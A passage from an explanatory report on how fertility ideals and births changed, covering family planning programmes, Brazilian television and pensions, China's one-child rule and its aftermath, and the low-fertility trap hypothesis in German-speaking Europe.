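Some family planning programmes have had much larger effects than the vouchers in Burkina Faso, but most also offered advice, health care or encouragement to have fewer children. In the Matlab district of Bangladesh, a programme that began in 1977 reduced the birth rate by about a quarter within two years. It also provided health care for children, and Rossi and Valente note that it cost about ten times as much as the average programme elsewhere. In Malawi's capital, a trial that combined free contraception with counselling and help with transport lowered the birth rate among recent mothers from 9 to 5 percent over two years, though some of them may only have postponed their next child.

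Bongaarts's 2020 analysis of African data, as summarized by Vogl, found that change in the strength of a country's family planning programme predicted changes in wanted fertility better than it predicted changes in unwanted fertility. If programmes worked mainly by supplying contraceptives, stronger ones should reduce unwanted births and leave wanted births much the same. Bongaarts concluded that programmes lower births at least as much by persuading people as by giving them access to contraception.

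There are other possible explanations. A government may strengthen its programme because its citizens already want smaller families. Reliable contraception can also lower the number of children couples aim for without persuading them. The village debates in Burkina Faso suggest that people are not easily persuaded, but a single meeting is a weak test of campaigns that run for years. Brazilian television is a stronger test because it showed small families to millions of viewers night after night.

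Persuasion can also be about contraception rather than family size. Rossi and Valente cite experiments in Zambia and Burkina Faso that addressed fears about side effects, particularly the mistaken belief that hormonal contraception causes lasting infertility. Contraceptive use rose and births fell in the short run. The women had learned about contraception's side effects and could still have wanted as many children as before.

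### Child survival and schooling

Parents' older wish for their children to survive and do well could have led to smaller families, for example through support for medicine and schools. But better survival, as with smallpox vaccination in Sweden, mostly reduces births and not the number of surviving children. Evidence from Indonesia after the Indian Ocean tsunami helps explain why. Vogl reports that birth rates rose among parents who had lost children, and also across communities where many children had died. Losing an older child had as much effect as losing one who might still have been breastfeeding, so the parents seem to have been replacing children deliberately, and the rise was not simply the return of fertility after breastfeeding stops.

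*Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition* (Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi, 2025) cites an estimate from a century of data that a 1 percent fall in child mortality lowers fertility by only 0.14 percent in the long run. Halving child mortality would therefore reduce births by about 9 percent. Suppose women have an average of six children each and one child in five dies, leaving 4.8 survivors. If the death rate drops to one in ten, they will have about 5.4 births and 4.9 surviving children. Lower child mortality alone therefore cannot explain a fall from six births to fewer than three. Parents must also have come to want fewer surviving children, or become better at avoiding unwanted births.

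Schooling has a larger effect. Gobbi and colleagues describe research showing that births fell by roughly 20 percent both in nineteenth-century Prussia, when school enrolment rose, and in the United States in the 1910s, when education became more valuable. Pensions can matter even more, because many parents rely on their children for support in old age. When Namibia expanded its pensions in the 1990s and Brazil raised rural pensions to the urban level in 1991, births fell by about 1 to 1.3 children per woman. This fits Dupas and colleagues' view that large families in West Africa partly substitute for savings and insurance.

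These studies are hard to reconcile with the broader record. In 2010, education and income could each account for about 60 percent of the variation in fertility between countries. But Gobbi and colleagues found that improvements in education, income or child survival since 1960 explained at most 7 percent of the variation in how far fertility fell. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, children's health improved greatly but births fell little, while in parts of Asia and Latin America, births fell much further than economic progress would predict.

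The 7 percent figure probably understates the effect of economic conditions. Europe and North America had completed most of their fertility decline by 1960, so births fell little further as they grew much richer, which weakens the correlation for the world as a whole. In low- and middle-income countries, by contrast, Vogl and Shoumitro Chatterjee found that fertility fell more where economies grew faster. Gobbi and colleagues argue that marriage and inheritance customs affect how strongly families respond to economic changes, which could explain why similar progress led to such different results.

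### The three questions

The number of children people wanted fell in most of these countries, and this accounts for perhaps half to three-quarters of the decline in births. It is much less certain that people would still want small families if the old conditions returned. The effect of pensions suggests that many parents had wanted extra children for security and stopped wanting them once the state provided it. Vogl describes a partial reversal in Brazil, where genetically engineered soy raised incomes but reduced women's job opportunities, and births rose. So for many parents, the advantages of a large family may have changed while their values stayed the same.

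Conditions caused part of the change, since schools, pensions and better child survival all reduced births. Family planning campaigns probably changed some people's wishes more directly, but their influence is hard to separate from that of the contraceptives they supplied and the economic changes happening at the same time.

Earlier values helped create the schools, vaccination programmes and pension systems. They also helped create the family planning programmes, though many of the people who held those values lived in other countries. In the 1960s, people in rich countries feared overpopulation, so their governments supported population control in poorer countries, even where people wanted large families. In 1994 a United Nations conference in Cairo changed the official aim to helping women have the number of children they want. The American government still provided 41 percent of all foreign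 aid for family planning in 2020–24, before it closed USAID in 2025.

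## Television and family size in Brazil

Brazil's total fertility rate fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, although its government never adopted a programme to reduce births. The generals who took power in 1964 were more interested in settling people near the country's remote borders, and for a time the law banned advertisements for contraceptives. Women relied mainly on sterilization and the pill. Schooling improved slowly, but the share of households with a television rose from 8 percent in 1970 to 81 percent in 1991.

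Brazilians of every class watched the evening soap operas, called *novelas*, on the Rede Globo network. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, studied whether the small families in these stories led viewers to have fewer children. They catalogued 115 novelas that Globo broadcast between 1965 and 1999. Among leading female characters aged 50 or under, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had one. In Globo's first ten years, when Brazilian women were having about six children each, almost every heroine was childless.

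The novelas showed small families but did not discuss family planning. The families were small partly because a typical plot followed four or five households, and large ones would have needed too many actors. Some of the writers were in political trouble with the military government and used their plots to criticize machismo and traditional religion. In a 2008 draft, La Ferrara and colleagues describe a discussion group from the 1990s in which women used photographs and drawings to portray a typical television family and an ordinary one. The women portrayed television families as small, rich and happy, and ordinary families as larger, poor and unhappy.

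### The arrival of the signal

Globo's signal reached different parts of Brazil at different dates:

| Year | Total fertility rate | Areas with the Globo signal, out of 3,659 |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 5.8 | 4 |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 1,300 |
| 1991 | 2.9 | 3,147 |

Globo's novelas may have sped up Brazil's fertility decline, but they did not start it, because fertility was already falling in the 1960s, when hardly anyone could receive the network.

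La Ferrara and colleagues measured how births changed in each area once the Globo signal arrived, and compared this with the change over the same years in areas whose signal had not changed. If yearly births per 100 women fell from 12 to 10 in a town that got the signal, and from 13 to 11.5 in a town that didn't, they would attribute the extra fall of 0.5 to Globo. Just comparing areas with and without the signal would have exaggerated its effect, because Globo reached the most developed areas first and women there already had fewer children.

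This comparison is only valid if births in the two towns would have fallen equally without Globo. That is more plausible because governments often gave broadcasting licences to political allies, for reasons unrelated to local birth rates. The researchers also found no extra decline in births in the ten years before the signal arrived, but an immediate one afterwards. Areas that would get the signal later did not already have fewer births, and a signal in a neighbouring area made no difference.

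These checks cannot rule out another change that reached an area at the same time as the signal, such as a new clinic or an electricity line. To reduce this risk, the researchers controlled for schooling, household wealth (including whether homes had electricity) and, in some comparisons, the number of doctors and nurses.

### How much births fell, and among whom

The signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5 percent of the average, according to passages from the published article quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012). This is about the same effect as 1.6 more years of schooling for women.

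Over the 35 years from age 15 to 49, this would add up to about 0.18 fewer children per woman. Brazil's total fertility rate fell by 2.9 between 1970 and 1991, so the signal would account for about 6 percent of the decline. (The estimate on Conversable Economist is about 7 percent.) The effect on people who watched may have been larger, because many households within range had no television. The method would also miss any influence that novelas had on the whole country at once, for example through magazines or conversation.

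The effect was largest among poorer and less educated women. La Ferrara and colleagues suggest that these women had less access to written information and knew fewer people with small families. The effect was concentrated among women over 25. Throughout this period, Brazilian women kept having their first child at about the same age, and fertility fell mostly because they stopped having children earlier. Births fell soon after the signal arrived, which suggests that some women were already undecided about having another child and knew how to avoid it.

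### Did the stories matter?

Television could have reduced births by taking up couples' evenings, without changing how many children they wanted. La Ferrara and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that what people watched also mattered.

Children's names provide one piece of evidence. For a random sample of 366 areas, the researchers checked whether the twenty most popular names for children born in 1994 included the name of a main character in that year's novelas. They found a match in 33 percent of areas with the signal and 8.5 percent of areas without it. Novela names tend to be unusual, so the matches are unlikely to be coincidence. However, only 47 areas in the sample lacked the signal, and parents can name a child after a character without wanting a family like the character's.

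The researchers also studied SBT, the second most popular network, which relied on programmes from Mexico and the United States that Brazilians found less true to life. Its arrival had no statistically significant effect on births. This is weak evidence that the content of Globo's stories affected births, because SBT reached few areas before 1991. In the 2008 draft, the margin of error for SBT's effect is wide enough to include an effect as large as Globo's.

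Third, the signal had a larger effect on women within four years of a leading character's age. Births also fell more in the year after a novela whose heroine rose in society. The heroines' ages and fortunes varied from year to year, so a steady national trend towards smaller families would not easily produce these patterns. The age result may partly reflect that women over 25 responded more strongly in general.

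TV Globo replied that its soaps reflected the trends of the time rather than causing them, according to The Communication Initiative. That may be true of the educated urban families its writers knew. But in Brazil as a whole, families in the 1960s and 1970s were far larger than those on screen.

### The pope's visit in 1991

In October 1991 Pope John Paul II spent ten days in Brazil, and his speeches encouraged people to have children. By chance, interviewers for the Demographic and Health Surveys were questioning Brazilian women about contraception and childbearing before, during and after his visit. Bassi and Rasul (2017) used this timing in *Persuasion* to measure his influence. They describe his messages as non-informative, presumably because Catholics already knew what the Church taught. Any response would therefore show the effect of persuasion rather than of new facts.

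The Pope spoke about family life far more than on his first visit in 1980. The American Economic Association's *The power of Papal persuasion* (2017) reports that he used the words "marriage" and "children" more than twice as often and spoke about abortion, contraceptives and sterilization, which his 1980 speeches had not mentioned. Bassi and Rasul found that the visit reduced women's intentions to use contraception by more than 40 percent and increased unprotected sex by 30 percent. Nine months later, births rose by 1.6 percent.

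Surveys in 1996 and 2006 showed no lasting effect of the visit on the number of children women had. Some couples probably had a child earlier than they had planned and then stopped at the same number. People's stated intentions can therefore change a lot without changing the size of their families. This does not show that persuasion in general fades, because ten days of speeches is far less exposure than years of nightly television.

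Popes' persuasion may last longer outside Brazil. According to the Kellogg Institute's summary of a later working paper, papal visits to 13 countries led to an estimated 220,000 to 251,000 additional births over the following two to five years. Birth rates rose most where the pope spoke about marriage, or about abortion and contraception, and fell where he condemned premarital sex. The additional births, too, might have happened later without the visits.

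### Pensions for rural workers

Brazil raised rural pensions to the urban level three months before the pope arrived. Until then, 95 percent of rural workers had no formal job and so had little prospect of a pension. The reform more than tripled the pensions rural workers could expect. In *Pensions and Fertility*, Danzer and Zyska (2023) compared rural women with urban women, whose pensions barely changed. They found that rural women's yearly chance of having a child soon fell by 8 percent, and that the full reduction of 1.3 children per woman came within twenty years.

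The short-run fall in fertility came entirely from women aged 30 to 44, whose chance of having a child dropped by 24 percent. It was strongest among women who already had several children and among mothers of sons. Danzer and Zyska argue that these women no longer needed extra children to support them in old age.

The novelas and the pensions both had their strongest effects on women late in their childbearing years, so this age pattern cannot show whether women had new aims or were responding to new constraints. The pension reform came too late to explain the Globo results, which mostly concern births in the 1980s.

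Pensions had a much larger estimated effect on completed family size than television did, though the two are hard to compare. Rural workers probably depended on their children more than most Brazilians did, and much else may have changed in the countryside over twenty years. The reform also affected births in more than one way. Khanna, Lay and colleagues found in *Female Labor Supply and Rural Pension Eligibility in Brazil* that the reform raised women's employment by nine percentage points, because women had to work to qualify. A job can make having another child more costly. Vogl notes that economic and social progress in general strongly predicted Brazil's fertility decline.

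### Asking viewers directly

Brazil's census recorded births but not attitudes. In India, the economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster studied cable television using surveys that asked women about their attitudes directly. The surveys covered 180 villages from 2001 to 2003, and 21 of the villages got cable during that time. La Ferrara (2015), in *Mass Media and Social Change*, reports that after cable arrived, women considered wife-beating acceptable in fewer situations. They also had more say in household decisions, had fewer children and sent more of them to school.

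The changes in births and schooling suggest that women had not merely learned from television which answers would please an interviewer. The study is therefore better evidence than the Brazilian one that television changed attitudes. It is less clear that television changed how many children women wanted, because a wife who gains more say at home may have the small family she had always wanted, against her husband's wishes.

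La Ferrara came closer to measuring that wish in Nigeria, where she used the locations of transmitters and hills to predict television signal strength in each area. Where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, women were about two percentage points less likely to want another child, although they had not had significantly fewer births. But women there were also less likely to have heard of AIDS, the opposite of what one would expect, so signal strength may partly reflect other differences between areas.

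### New aims or new information?

La Ferrara distinguishes between television that gives viewers information and television that changes their preferences, and says that researchers can rarely separate the two. Suppose two Brazilian mothers of four watch the same novela. One has always wanted a comfortable home, and concludes that a fifth child would prevent her from having one. The other comes to admire the heroine's independence and no longer sees motherhood as her main purpose in life. Both stop at four children, and census data would not show that only the second mother's preferences changed.

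The first mother may also have wrongly concluded that the families on screen were rich because they had few children, when in fact the writers had made them rich. Her wish for a smaller family would then depend on a false belief, and she might give it up if she found out.

The results from Brazil could reflect imitation or learning, since a viewer may imitate a heroine of her own age but may also learn more from someone whose life resembles hers. Researchers had better evidence of learning in the United States. La Ferrara describes a study of *16 and Pregnant*, an MTV programme about teenage mothers, which found that the show reduced teenage births and that online searches for birth control rose. Nobody has comparable records of what Brazilian viewers wanted to know in the 1980s.

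Novelas could also have changed the cost of children indirectly, by leading women to take jobs and therefore want fewer children. In *Does Watching Women Work, Work?*, Gonzalez (2025) found that Latin American women who had seen more independent female characters in their youth were more likely to join the labour force. In Brazil, however, La Ferrara and colleagues found that controlling for women's employment left their estimate of Globo's effect almost unchanged.

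### The three questions

Some Brazilian women probably came to want fewer children because of what they watched on television. Their deeper values need not have changed, since a woman can learn that a small family serves her existing aims better. Putting people back in the old conditions would not show whether a woman's values had changed or she had only learned something, because switching off the signal would not make her forget what she had learned. The pension reform is easier to judge, because its effect can be explained without any change in aims.

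Conditions caused part of the change. The signal reached different places at different times, which provides good evidence that television reduced births, though only modestly. But television mainly showed people how others lived, so this is a case of diffusion. Broadcasting made diffusion much faster than it had been in Europe, where small families spread through migration and personal contact.

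Earlier values helped to produce these conditions, but almost nobody was aiming at smaller families. The military government, which had wanted more people on Brazil's borders, favoured Globo and subsidized loans for television sets to unite the country and control political information. Globo wanted large audiences, and viewers wanted entertainment. The network nevertheless led Brazilians to have fewer children, and La Ferrara describes its social effects as mostly by-products. Viewers chose to watch the novelas but did not choose to have them influence how many children they wanted, which bears on whether that influence was legitimate.

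## China's birth limits and the wishes of the generation raised under them

China's government, unlike Brazil's, spent more than forty years trying to reduce births, first through a campaign and then through a one-child rule. It now wants births to rise. Couples living under the limits could still want more children than the state allowed. But people who grew up under them saw small families around them, and many had no siblings, which may have changed how many children they later wanted.

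### Births fell before the one-child rule

China's fertility fell most steeply in the 1970s. The total fertility rate dropped from 5.7 in 1969 to 2.7 in 1978, and then only to 2.5 by 1988 (Batson 2018, *Chinese population controls before the one-child policy*). The government's slogan in the 1970s was "later, longer, fewer", meaning later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. Officials allowed two children in cities and three in the countryside, and heavily pressured women who became pregnant beyond that limit to have abortions.

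Several provinces began restricting couples to one child in late 1979, and the government announced the rule nationally in September 1980. Officials enforced it most strictly among members of the Han majority living in cities. *Who Benefits From Being an Only Child?* lists the main exceptions. Couples could get permission for a second child if they belonged to an ethnic minority, if their first child had a disability, or if they lived in the countryside and their first child was a girl. Even so, China had 145 million only children by 2010, when the fertility rate was about 1.5 births per woman.

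The government allowed every couple two children from January 2016 and three from 2021, but fertility kept falling. Chen and Gietel-Basten (2025), in *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals*, cite a United Nations estimate of 1.00 births per woman for 2023, and Asia Society's *China 5* gives an estimate of 0.96 for 2025.

| Year | Limit in force | Total fertility rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | None | 5.7 |
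| 1978 | Two children in cities, three in the countryside | 2.7 |
| 1988 | One child, with exceptions | 2.5 |
| 2010 | One child, with more exceptions | 1.5 |
| 2023 | Three children | 1.00 |
| 2025 | Three children | 0.96 |

Researchers disagree about how much the one-child rule added to the decline. In *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China*, Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019) built a "synthetic China" from other countries' records to estimate what would have happened without the one-child rule or the campaign of the 1970s. They found that the campaign had contributed a great deal to the decline and the one-child rule much less.

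*Fertility Fell Sharply in China Recent Decades*, from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, describes a study that estimated a larger effect for the rule. The researchers compared Han women with women from ethnic minorities, who were largely exempt, and attributed 38 percent of the decline to the rule. Minorities more often lived in poor and remote regions, where births might have fallen later anyway, so the comparison may exaggerate the rule's effect.

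### What people told interviewers

Surveys of ideal family size in China go back only to about 1980, after most of the fall in births, so nobody knows whether the women who were having almost six children each in 1969 had wanted that many. N-IUSSP's *Son preference as a new twist in China's low fertility* summarizes an analysis of 227 such surveys, in which the average ideal was 2.13 children in the 1980s, 1.90 in the 1990s and 1.67 after 2000.

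People also had reason to give a low number when asked how many children they wanted. The local family planning offices that punished couples for unapproved births also ran many of the surveys. In a Sichuan county in 1987, a researcher asked women how many children they wanted, then had them choose between cards that showed families of different sizes. Their answers averaged 1.73 children, but their card choices implied about half a child more.

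The end of the one-child rule made it possible to test how much the limits had lowered the number of children people said was ideal. In an earlier study summarized by the London School of Economics, Chen and Gietel-Basten used surveys of married city residents from 2014 and 2018. Couples in which either partner was an only child could already have two children in 2014, so the two-child rule changed nothing for them. Compared with those couples, people who had just gained the right to a second child raised their ideal by about 0.2 children. The increase would probably have been much larger if people had merely been hiding their wishes, and the researchers concluded that the low ideals were largely genuine.

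The average ideal number of children hardly changed among the newly eligible couples but fell by 0.19 among the others, perhaps because the interviewers had reworded the question. The estimate holds only if the new wording affected both groups equally.

Some later surveys found that people's ideal number of children was higher. The average among married women in comparable national surveys rose from 1.72 in 2001 to 1.98 in 2017, as the government relaxed the limits. *The Invisible threshold of childbearing*, a 2026 study of 5,455 adults, found an average of 1.94, with more than half wanting exactly two children. City residents wanted 1.75 on average and unmarried people 1.71. The figure for unmarried people, which matters most for future births, is well below replacement.

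### Only children and people with siblings

One likely way the rule could have changed people's wishes is by leaving them without siblings. Only children in China want fewer children than people with siblings do, but their parents may also have wanted small families and passed that wish on. To separate the two explanations, Chen and Gietel-Basten compared people born just before 1980 with people born just after. Both groups' parents had much the same wishes, but the younger group was more likely to grow up without siblings because of the rule.

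The study covered Han city residents under 50, whom interviewers had asked how many children they would want if there were no policy limits. At the 1980 birth-year cutoff, the share of only children jumped from 27 to 42 percent, and the average ideal number of children dropped from 1.72 to 1.62. About 15 in every 100 people had become only children because of the one-child rule. If they account for the whole drop of 0.10, they want on average about 0.64 fewer children each than they otherwise would have (0.10 divided by 0.155). Other versions of the calculation mostly gave reductions between 0.55 and 0.70.

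The drop appeared among both men and women. It also appeared among people who had left school before China expanded its universities in 1999, so better access to higher education cannot explain it. People with siblings showed no drop, which suggests that the rule worked through family size. However, parents who had a second child after 1980 had often defied the rule or obtained an exemption, so they probably wanted more children than average, and their influence on their children could have hidden a drop.

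The effect on wanting at least two children is much less certain, ranging from 19 to 67 percentage points depending on the method. With so few birth years to compare, a stricter test also made the result for the ideal number of children statistically insignificant in three of the 11 versions. Evidence from other countries is mixed. Chen and Gietel-Basten cite a Swedish study in which an extra sibling from a twin birth did not affect how many children people had, and a Norwegian study in which an extra sibling led men to have more children and women to have fewer.

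Even if the estimate is right, a lack of siblings explains only a small part of why people in China want so few children, because those born just before the rule already wanted only 1.72. Both groups grew up with the same slogans and the same fines for extra births, so the comparison would not show any effect these had on everyone's wishes.

The effect on actual births looks much smaller. Yin (2024), in *Intergenerational transmission of fertility*, estimated this effect from differences in how much birth limits had affected each region and age group. If a husband and wife each had one more sibling, they had only 0.034 to 0.068 more children. But Yin's data come from 2010 and 2014, when the limits still prevented many couples from acting on their wishes. The effect was stronger in rural areas, where officials enforced the limits less strictly, and couples with more siblings were also more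 likely to break them.

Emigrants show what people do once the rule no longer applies to them. IZA's *The long shadow of China's one-child policy* describes research by Siyuan Lin, Laura Argys and Susan Averett on Chinese women who had moved to the United States. Women who had lived longer under the rule had fewer children than similar women with less exposure, even after the researchers controlled for the size of the family each woman grew up in. This suggests that the small-family culture had an influence of its own. However, women with longer exposure had often arrived at an older age, and emigrating in one's late twenties can delay or prevent births for other reasons.

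### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea never had a one-child rule, but their birth rates also fell steeply. South Korea's total fertility rate fell from about 4.5 in 1970 to about 1.1 in 2005, and Taiwan's fell from about 4 in 1970 to 0.9 in 2010, well below China's at the time. In both places, schooling expanded quickly, people moved from farms to crowded cities, and parents came to face expensive housing and long working hours. China went through similar changes later, so its birth rate might have fallen as low without the rule.

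From the 1960s, however, both governments ran family planning programmes that urged couples to have fewer children. Their experience shows that very low fertility does not require compulsion, but it cannot separate the effects of schooling and housing from those of official persuasion. It is also a poor guide to timing, because China was much poorer when its fertility rate reached 2.7 than either of them had been at the same rate.

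China differs more in what people want. In Taiwan and South Korea, as in most places with very low fertility, people generally still called two children ideal while having fewer. In Chinese cities, as Chen and Gietel-Basten point out, the ideal fell below two as well. If schooling, housing and work were the only causes, one might expect people in Shanghai, like people in Seoul, to want two children but feel unable to have them. This is the best argument that the one-child rule affected wishes, but surveys from places without such a rule weaken it. They have also found ideals below replacement in Hong Kong and, in the early 2000s, in German-speaking Europe.

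### Too many births, then too few

Around 1980 a group led by Song Jian, a missile scientist, projected that China would have more than four billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each. But births per woman had halved in the previous ten years.

Planners then had to wait decades to see the full result of their policy. Vogl notes that China's fertility rate fell below 2.1 more than thirty years ago, but deaths began to outnumber births only recently. The large generations born earlier were still having children, so the population kept growing even though women were having too few children to replace themselves. A government that watched only population size would have seen little reason to change course.

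The forecasts were wrong again when the government tried to raise births instead of lowering them. When it repealed the one-child rule in 2016, forecasters expected 14.33 million births in 2025, according to *Can China reverse its demographic decline?* (Yi, 2026). There were 7.92 million. *China birth rate hits lowest since 1949 in blow to baby drive* (Fortune, 2026) points out that China has fewer potential mothers, partly because of the rule. But the women who gave birth in 2025 were all alive in 2016, so forecasters could have counted them. Their main error was probably overestimating how many children these women would have.

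Since 2025 the government has offered parents 3,600 yuan (about 530 dollars) a year for each child under three and waived fees for the last year of kindergarten. More than 25 million young children had received the 2026 payment by August, according to Xinhua's *China fosters birth-friendly environment with better services* (2026). The government has also taxed condoms, as Arab News reported. In October 2026 the cabinet called for more help through taxes, housing and social security. According to Reuters' *China aims to stabilise number of new births with policy support* (2026), the authorities have also vowed to foster "positive attitudes towards marriage and childbearing", so they are now trying to change people's wishes directly.

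Births have not recovered. Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026) gives 10.62 million for 2021 and 9.02 million for 2023. Births rose to 9.54 million in 2024, the Year of the Dragon, which many Chinese parents consider lucky, then fell to 7.92 million in 2025. It is too early to judge the payments by these numbers, because most babies born in 2025 were conceived before the payments began.

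Marriages give an indication of future births, because few unmarried couples in China have children. In the first nine months of 2026, 4.65 million couples married, the fewest for that period in 18 years, according to Yicai Global's *New Marriages in China Sink to 18-Year Low in First Nine Months* (2026). Marriages in the third quarter fell 15 percent from a year earlier.

People who want between 1.7 and 1.9 children on average are having about one, so low ideals cannot fully explain these figures. Some are postponing births and may have them later, but many probably face obstacles that 3,600 yuan a year does little to remove. The gap between wishes and births suggests that financial barriers still matter, although LSE's account suggests that they are no longer the problem if people's aspirations have fundamentally changed.

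### The three questions

The rule probably changed some people's wishes. When the government lifted it, people in cities still wanted fewer than two children on average, and emigrants who had lived under it longest had fewer children in a country without it. These findings come closer than the earlier cases to testing what happens when people return to the old conditions, but the test is incomplete because ending the rule did not bring back cheap housing or farm work for children. Chen and Gietel-Basten also suggest that only children learned from their own upbringing how much money and attention a child takes, which may be a belief about what raising a child requires rather than a deeper value.

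The conditions people grew up in caused part of the change in how many children they wanted, and the sudden start of the one-child rule in 1980 provides unusually good evidence of this. But the measured effect of growing up without siblings is small across the whole population. The experience of Taiwan and South Korea suggests that schooling, housing and work would have greatly reduced births even without the rule.

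Earlier values helped to produce the rule, but they were mainly those of officials, who put what they saw as the country's economic needs ahead of couples' wishes. These officials meant the limits on births to be temporary. Their successors now need people to want larger families, but many people learned from living under the rule to do without them.

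## German-speaking Europe and the low-fertility trap

Germany and Austria never limited births, but young women there have also said that fewer than two children would be ideal. Births in both countries dropped in the 1970s, earlier than in the rest of Europe. In 2001, about a generation later, interviewers for Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, asked people how many children they would personally like to have or would have liked to have had. Young women in the two countries gave an average of 1.7.

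Joshua Goldstein, Wolfgang Lutz and Maria Rita Testa reported this result in 2003. They suggested that these women had grown up among families with one or two children and taken that size as their standard. If so, a fall in births could later lower the number of children people want, which would lower births again.

Lutz, Skirbekk and Testa (2006), in *The Low Fertility Trap Hypothesis*, developed this into a theory of how low birth rates could keep themselves low. They called it a trap because countries get into it without meaning to, governments dislike it, and leaving it may be very hard. (A couple who want one child and have one may see nothing to escape from.)

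Lutz and colleagues wanted to state a hypothesis precise enough to test, not to predict that births would keep falling. They did so partly because official forecasters assumed, without explaining why, that fertility would recover. The United Nations expected countries with fertility below 1.3 children per woman to return to 1.85. Yet in Italy and Austria, each successive cohort of women born since the mid-1930s had ended up with fewer children than the one before.

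### Three loops

The first loop is arithmetic and doesn't require anyone to want fewer children than before. At a total fertility rate of 1.4, which is two-thirds of replacement level, 900,000 women will have about 600,000 daughters who grow up to be potential mothers, and those daughters will have about 400,000. If fertility then jumped to 2.1, births would stop falling but would stay at less than half their original level, unless immigrants made up the difference. The loop is already operating in Germany, where deaths exceeded births by 352,000 in 2025. The news agency BSS reports that Germany's statistics office, Destatis, partly blames the small number of people born in the 1990s, who are now reaching the usual age for having children.

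In the second loop, which Goldstein and his co-authors had suggested, young people form their ideals from the families they see, including their own, their friends' and those in the media. Lutz and colleagues expect a long delay before ideals change, as in poorer countries, where people kept wanting large families for decades after child mortality had fallen. The delay makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because an ideal that stays at two children might mean that the loop does not exist or that it has not started yet.

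The third loop is economic and comes from the relative income hypothesis of Richard Easterlin, an American economist. In 1980 he argued that couples decide whether they can afford children by comparing the income they expect with the standard of living they grew up with. People absorb that standard at home without noticing, so one generation "views a car as a luxury and the next, a necessity". Suppose two couples want the same number of children and both expect to earn 40,000 euros a year. The couple who grew up in households that lived on 30,000 feel well off and start a family, while the couple who grew up on 60,000 decide to wait.

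Low fertility could widen this gap by raising aspirations and lowering future income. Children with fewer siblings get a larger share of their parents' money, which raises the standard of living they are used to. An ageing population also leads governments to cut pensions, usually most deeply for people who are still young.

Easterlin expected the opposite. He thought that a small generation would face less competition for jobs, earn more and have more children, so he predicted a baby boom for the 1990s, which never came. Lutz and colleagues therefore kept his idea about aspirations but dropped the one about small generations. They cite studies of regions in the United States and Sweden that found young workers did worse where there were fewer of them, possibly because firms moved away from places short of young people.

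Their own evidence for the third loop is a comparison of incomes in Britain, Sweden and Japan. In all three, workers aged 25 to 34 earned less than those aged 45 to 54, and the gap was proportionally wider in the 1990s than in the 1970s. Younger workers nearly always earn less than people in mid-career, so only the change over time is informative, and young people's longer education could explain some of it. The comparison also uses what older workers were earning at the time, whereas Easterlin's argument is about what parents earned while their children were growing up.

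### Small families in the neighbourhood

The main evidence for the second loop comes from Testa and Grilli's *The influence of childbearing regional contexts on ideal family size in Europe* (2006). They used the 2001 Eurobarometer to compare regions within the 15 countries then in the European Union. For each region, they calculated the average number of children that people aged 40 to 60 had, which ranged from 1.0 to 3.2. They then tested whether this average predicted the ideal family size of people aged 20 to 39 in the same region.

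Young people were more likely to prefer a small family in regions where the older generation had had fewer children. The relationship was stronger where the older generation had not replaced itself, and strongest where it had averaged fewer than 1.5 children. In those regions, the two-child ideal became less common and the one-child ideal more common. This could explain why ideals had not yet fallen in most of Europe, since few regions had had such low fertility for long enough.

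But all the answers came from one survey in one year, so they show how regions differed, not how any region changed. In a city where flats have been small and expensive for fifty years, older people will have had few children and younger people will want few, even if neither generation influenced the other. Religion or women's jobs could produce the same pattern. To show that young people learn from the families around them, researchers would need to see ideals fall in a region after its families had become smaller, while its rents and wages stayed much the same.

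### An illustrative model

Lutz and colleagues drew their loops as a diagram, without equations. The following model of the second loop is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose each generation starts from its parents' ideal and moves part of the way towards the number of children that families actually have:

next ideal = ideal + a × (actual − ideal)

The value of a ranges from 0, where young people ignore the families around them, to 1, where they copy them exactly. Suppose also that people always have g fewer children than their ideal, because of money, late marriage or infertility. If the ideal is 2.2, g is 0.5 and a is 0.3, families have 1.7 children on average, and the next generation's ideal is 2.2 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 2.05. That generation has 1.55 children on average, and the ideal of the generation after it is 1.9. The ideal falls by a × g, or 0.15, every generation,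 and the model includes nothing that would stop the decline.

The ideal falls because of the gap between how many children people want and how many they have. Without this gap, young people would see families that matched their parents' ideal, and the ideal would stay at 2.2. The third loop could strengthen the second by widening the gap. If rising aspirations increased it from 0.5 to 0.8, the ideal would fall by 0.24 per generation instead of 0.15.

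Now suppose that something also draws people towards wanting two children, whatever they see around them. It could be a social norm or a biological inclination. Call its strength b:

next ideal = ideal − a × g + b × (2 − ideal)

The pull back toward two children strengthens as the ideal falls further below two, until it offsets the downward pressure and the ideal settles at 2 − ag/b. With b at 0.3, the ideal settles at 1.5 children. People still have 0.5 fewer children than they want, so they have one on average.

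| Generation | Ideal with no pull | Ideal with b = 0.3 | Ideal with b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 1.99 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.84 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.74 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 1.62 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.52 | 1.75 |

The dispute over the trap is largely about whether this pull exists and how strong it is. The three columns are almost identical after three generations, or roughly ninety years, and only later show whether the ideal is levelling off or heading towards zero. A drop of 0.15 per generation is about 0.05 per decade, too small for most national surveys to detect.

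The rule also has a problem outside rich countries. In many poorer countries women had more children than they wanted, so by this rule their daughters should have wanted larger families, but desired family size fell. Schooling, pensions and other changes in those decades must have outweighed whatever young people learned from the families around them. Such changes could outweigh it in Europe as well, whether they raise or lower desired family size.

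### Asking the same question again

Lutz and colleagues expected the 2006 Eurobarometer to provide a test, because interviewers would repeat the 2001 question about personal ideal family size word for word. If young people were learning to want small families from the small families around them, ideal family size should have kept falling in Germany and Austria, and perhaps started to fall in other countries where fertility had been low for years.

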